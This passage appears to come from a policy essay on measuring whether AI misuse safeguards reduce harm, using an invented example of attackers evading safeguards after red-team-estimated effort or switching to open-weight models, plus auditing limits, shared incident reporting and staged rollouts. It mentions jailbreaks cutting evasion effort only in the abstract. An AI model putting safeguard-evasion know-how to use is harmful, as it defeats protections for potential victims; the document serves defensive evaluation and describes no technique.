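4. The developer combines these parts into an argument that the remaining risk is low.

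In an invented example, 1,000 people each year want to carry out a certain attack. Without AI, 5 per cent would succeed, and with the developer's assistant 20 per cent would. The red team finds that getting past the safeguards takes about 40 hours, and the developer estimates that only 100 of the people would put in that much work.

If the other 900 work without AI, they carry out 45 successful attacks and the people who evade the safeguards carry out 20, for a total of 65. Without safeguards there would be 200, so the safeguards seem to prevent 135.

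Now suppose 600 of the 900 blocked people switch to an open-weight model, and 15 per cent of them succeed. They carry out 90 successful attacks, and the other 300, who work unaided, carry out 15. Adding the 20 attacks by people who evade the safeguards brings the total to 125.

| Situation | Successful attacks a year | Attacks the safeguards prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant without safeguards | 200 | – |
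| Safeguards, and nobody switches | 65 | 135 |
| Safeguards, and 600 people switch to a weaker open model | 125 | 75 |
| Safeguards, and 600 people switch to an equally good open model | 155 | 45 |

In the third row, a safety case that left out alternatives would overstate the benefit of these safeguards by a factor of almost two. Including alternatives also lets the developer revise the estimate when a stronger open model appears, even if the developer's own system has not changed.

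Developers could misuse this calculation. If the assistant did not exist and two-thirds of the 1,000 people used the weaker open model, there would be about 117 successful attacks. The developer could correctly say that its guarded assistant adds only about 8 attacks. But the open model's existence would not justify removing the safeguards, because the assistant would then add about 83.

The measure of risk after release works in a similar way. If someone published a jailbreak that cut the effort from 40 hours to one, and 700 people were willing to spend an hour, the total would rise to at least 155. The developer would know, before confirming any attack, that it had to repair the safeguard quickly.

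Estimates of what attackers will choose to do are the least reliable. A red team can measure how long an attack takes its members, but they are usually more skilled than a typical novice and have different reasons for persisting. Hardly anyone knows what share of real attackers would give up after an hour or a weekend, or how many would look for another model.

Better experiments could reduce this uncertainty. An uplift study could give some participants the guarded assistant, some an open-weight model and some only a search engine, and compare their results on a harmless stand-in task. A fourth group could start with the guarded assistant but be free to switch to any other tool. Researchers would record how many people switched, how long they took to switch and how well they did afterwards. Volunteers may not behave as criminals would, but the results would still be better evidence than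 a guess.

### Looking beyond one company

An auditor of the company with the fraud classifier could truthfully report that scam campaigns on its chatbot fell by 60 per cent, from 200 to 80. But campaigns across the chatbot and the hosted open model combined fell by only 24 per cent, from 250 to 190. The auditor could not see this difference even with complete access to the company's weights, logs and staff, because the 60 additional campaigns on the open model are in another company's records.

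The auditor can still stop the company from overstating its results. The company may be accurate in saying that confirmed scam campaigns on its service fell by 60 per cent, but saying that its classifier cut fraud by 60 per cent makes a claim about the world outside the company. The auditor can also check whether the company kept a usable count from before it introduced the classifier, whether banned users return under new names, and whether blocked fraudsters have moved to another risk area on the same service.

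One company's decision to withhold a dangerous model has a similar limit. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* notes that another company can freely publish the kind of model that the first considers too dangerous to release openly. An audit of the first company would find its decision sound, but would not show whether attackers could still get the same capability elsewhere.

Shared incident data could show more. Each provider and hosting company could send a trusted body, such as a national cyber agency, a short record of every confirmed case:

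- the date and the risk area
- what the user was trying to do, and whether it worked
- the model involved, if known
- how the company detected the case, and whether its detection method had changed
- a coded form of the account's email address, payment details or network addresses

The coded details would let the body recognise when a user banned by one provider in March appeared at another in April, without giving either company the other's customer list. Companies would need strict limits on who could see these records and how long the body kept them, since some of the people listed will be innocent.

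The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU code of practice provides a starting point because it includes incident reporting for the general-purpose models with the greatest potential for widespread harm. But a system designed for serious incidents will miss most of the small cases needed to estimate displacement. The agency would also need counts of ordinary fraud and attempted hacking, with every company using the same definitions.

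Privately run models would remain the largest gap in measurement. Reports from victims can partly fill it if investigators record signs of AI use and keep any prompts they recover. Loui was able to describe the instructions in the Argentine attack, which suggests that such evidence sometimes survives. A national agency could investigate a random sample of attacks in depth each quarter and use it to estimate how many involved an open model. If it relied only on the attacks that victims chose to report, it would probably hear more about large organisations than about small clinics.

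Providers could make all these data more useful by introducing a new safeguard in stages. For example, a company might switch on its fraud classifier in five randomly chosen regions in March and in the others in June, while the trusted body counted scams written with other models in every region. If those scams rose mainly in the first five regions between March and June, displacement would explain the rise much better than a general increase in fraud would.
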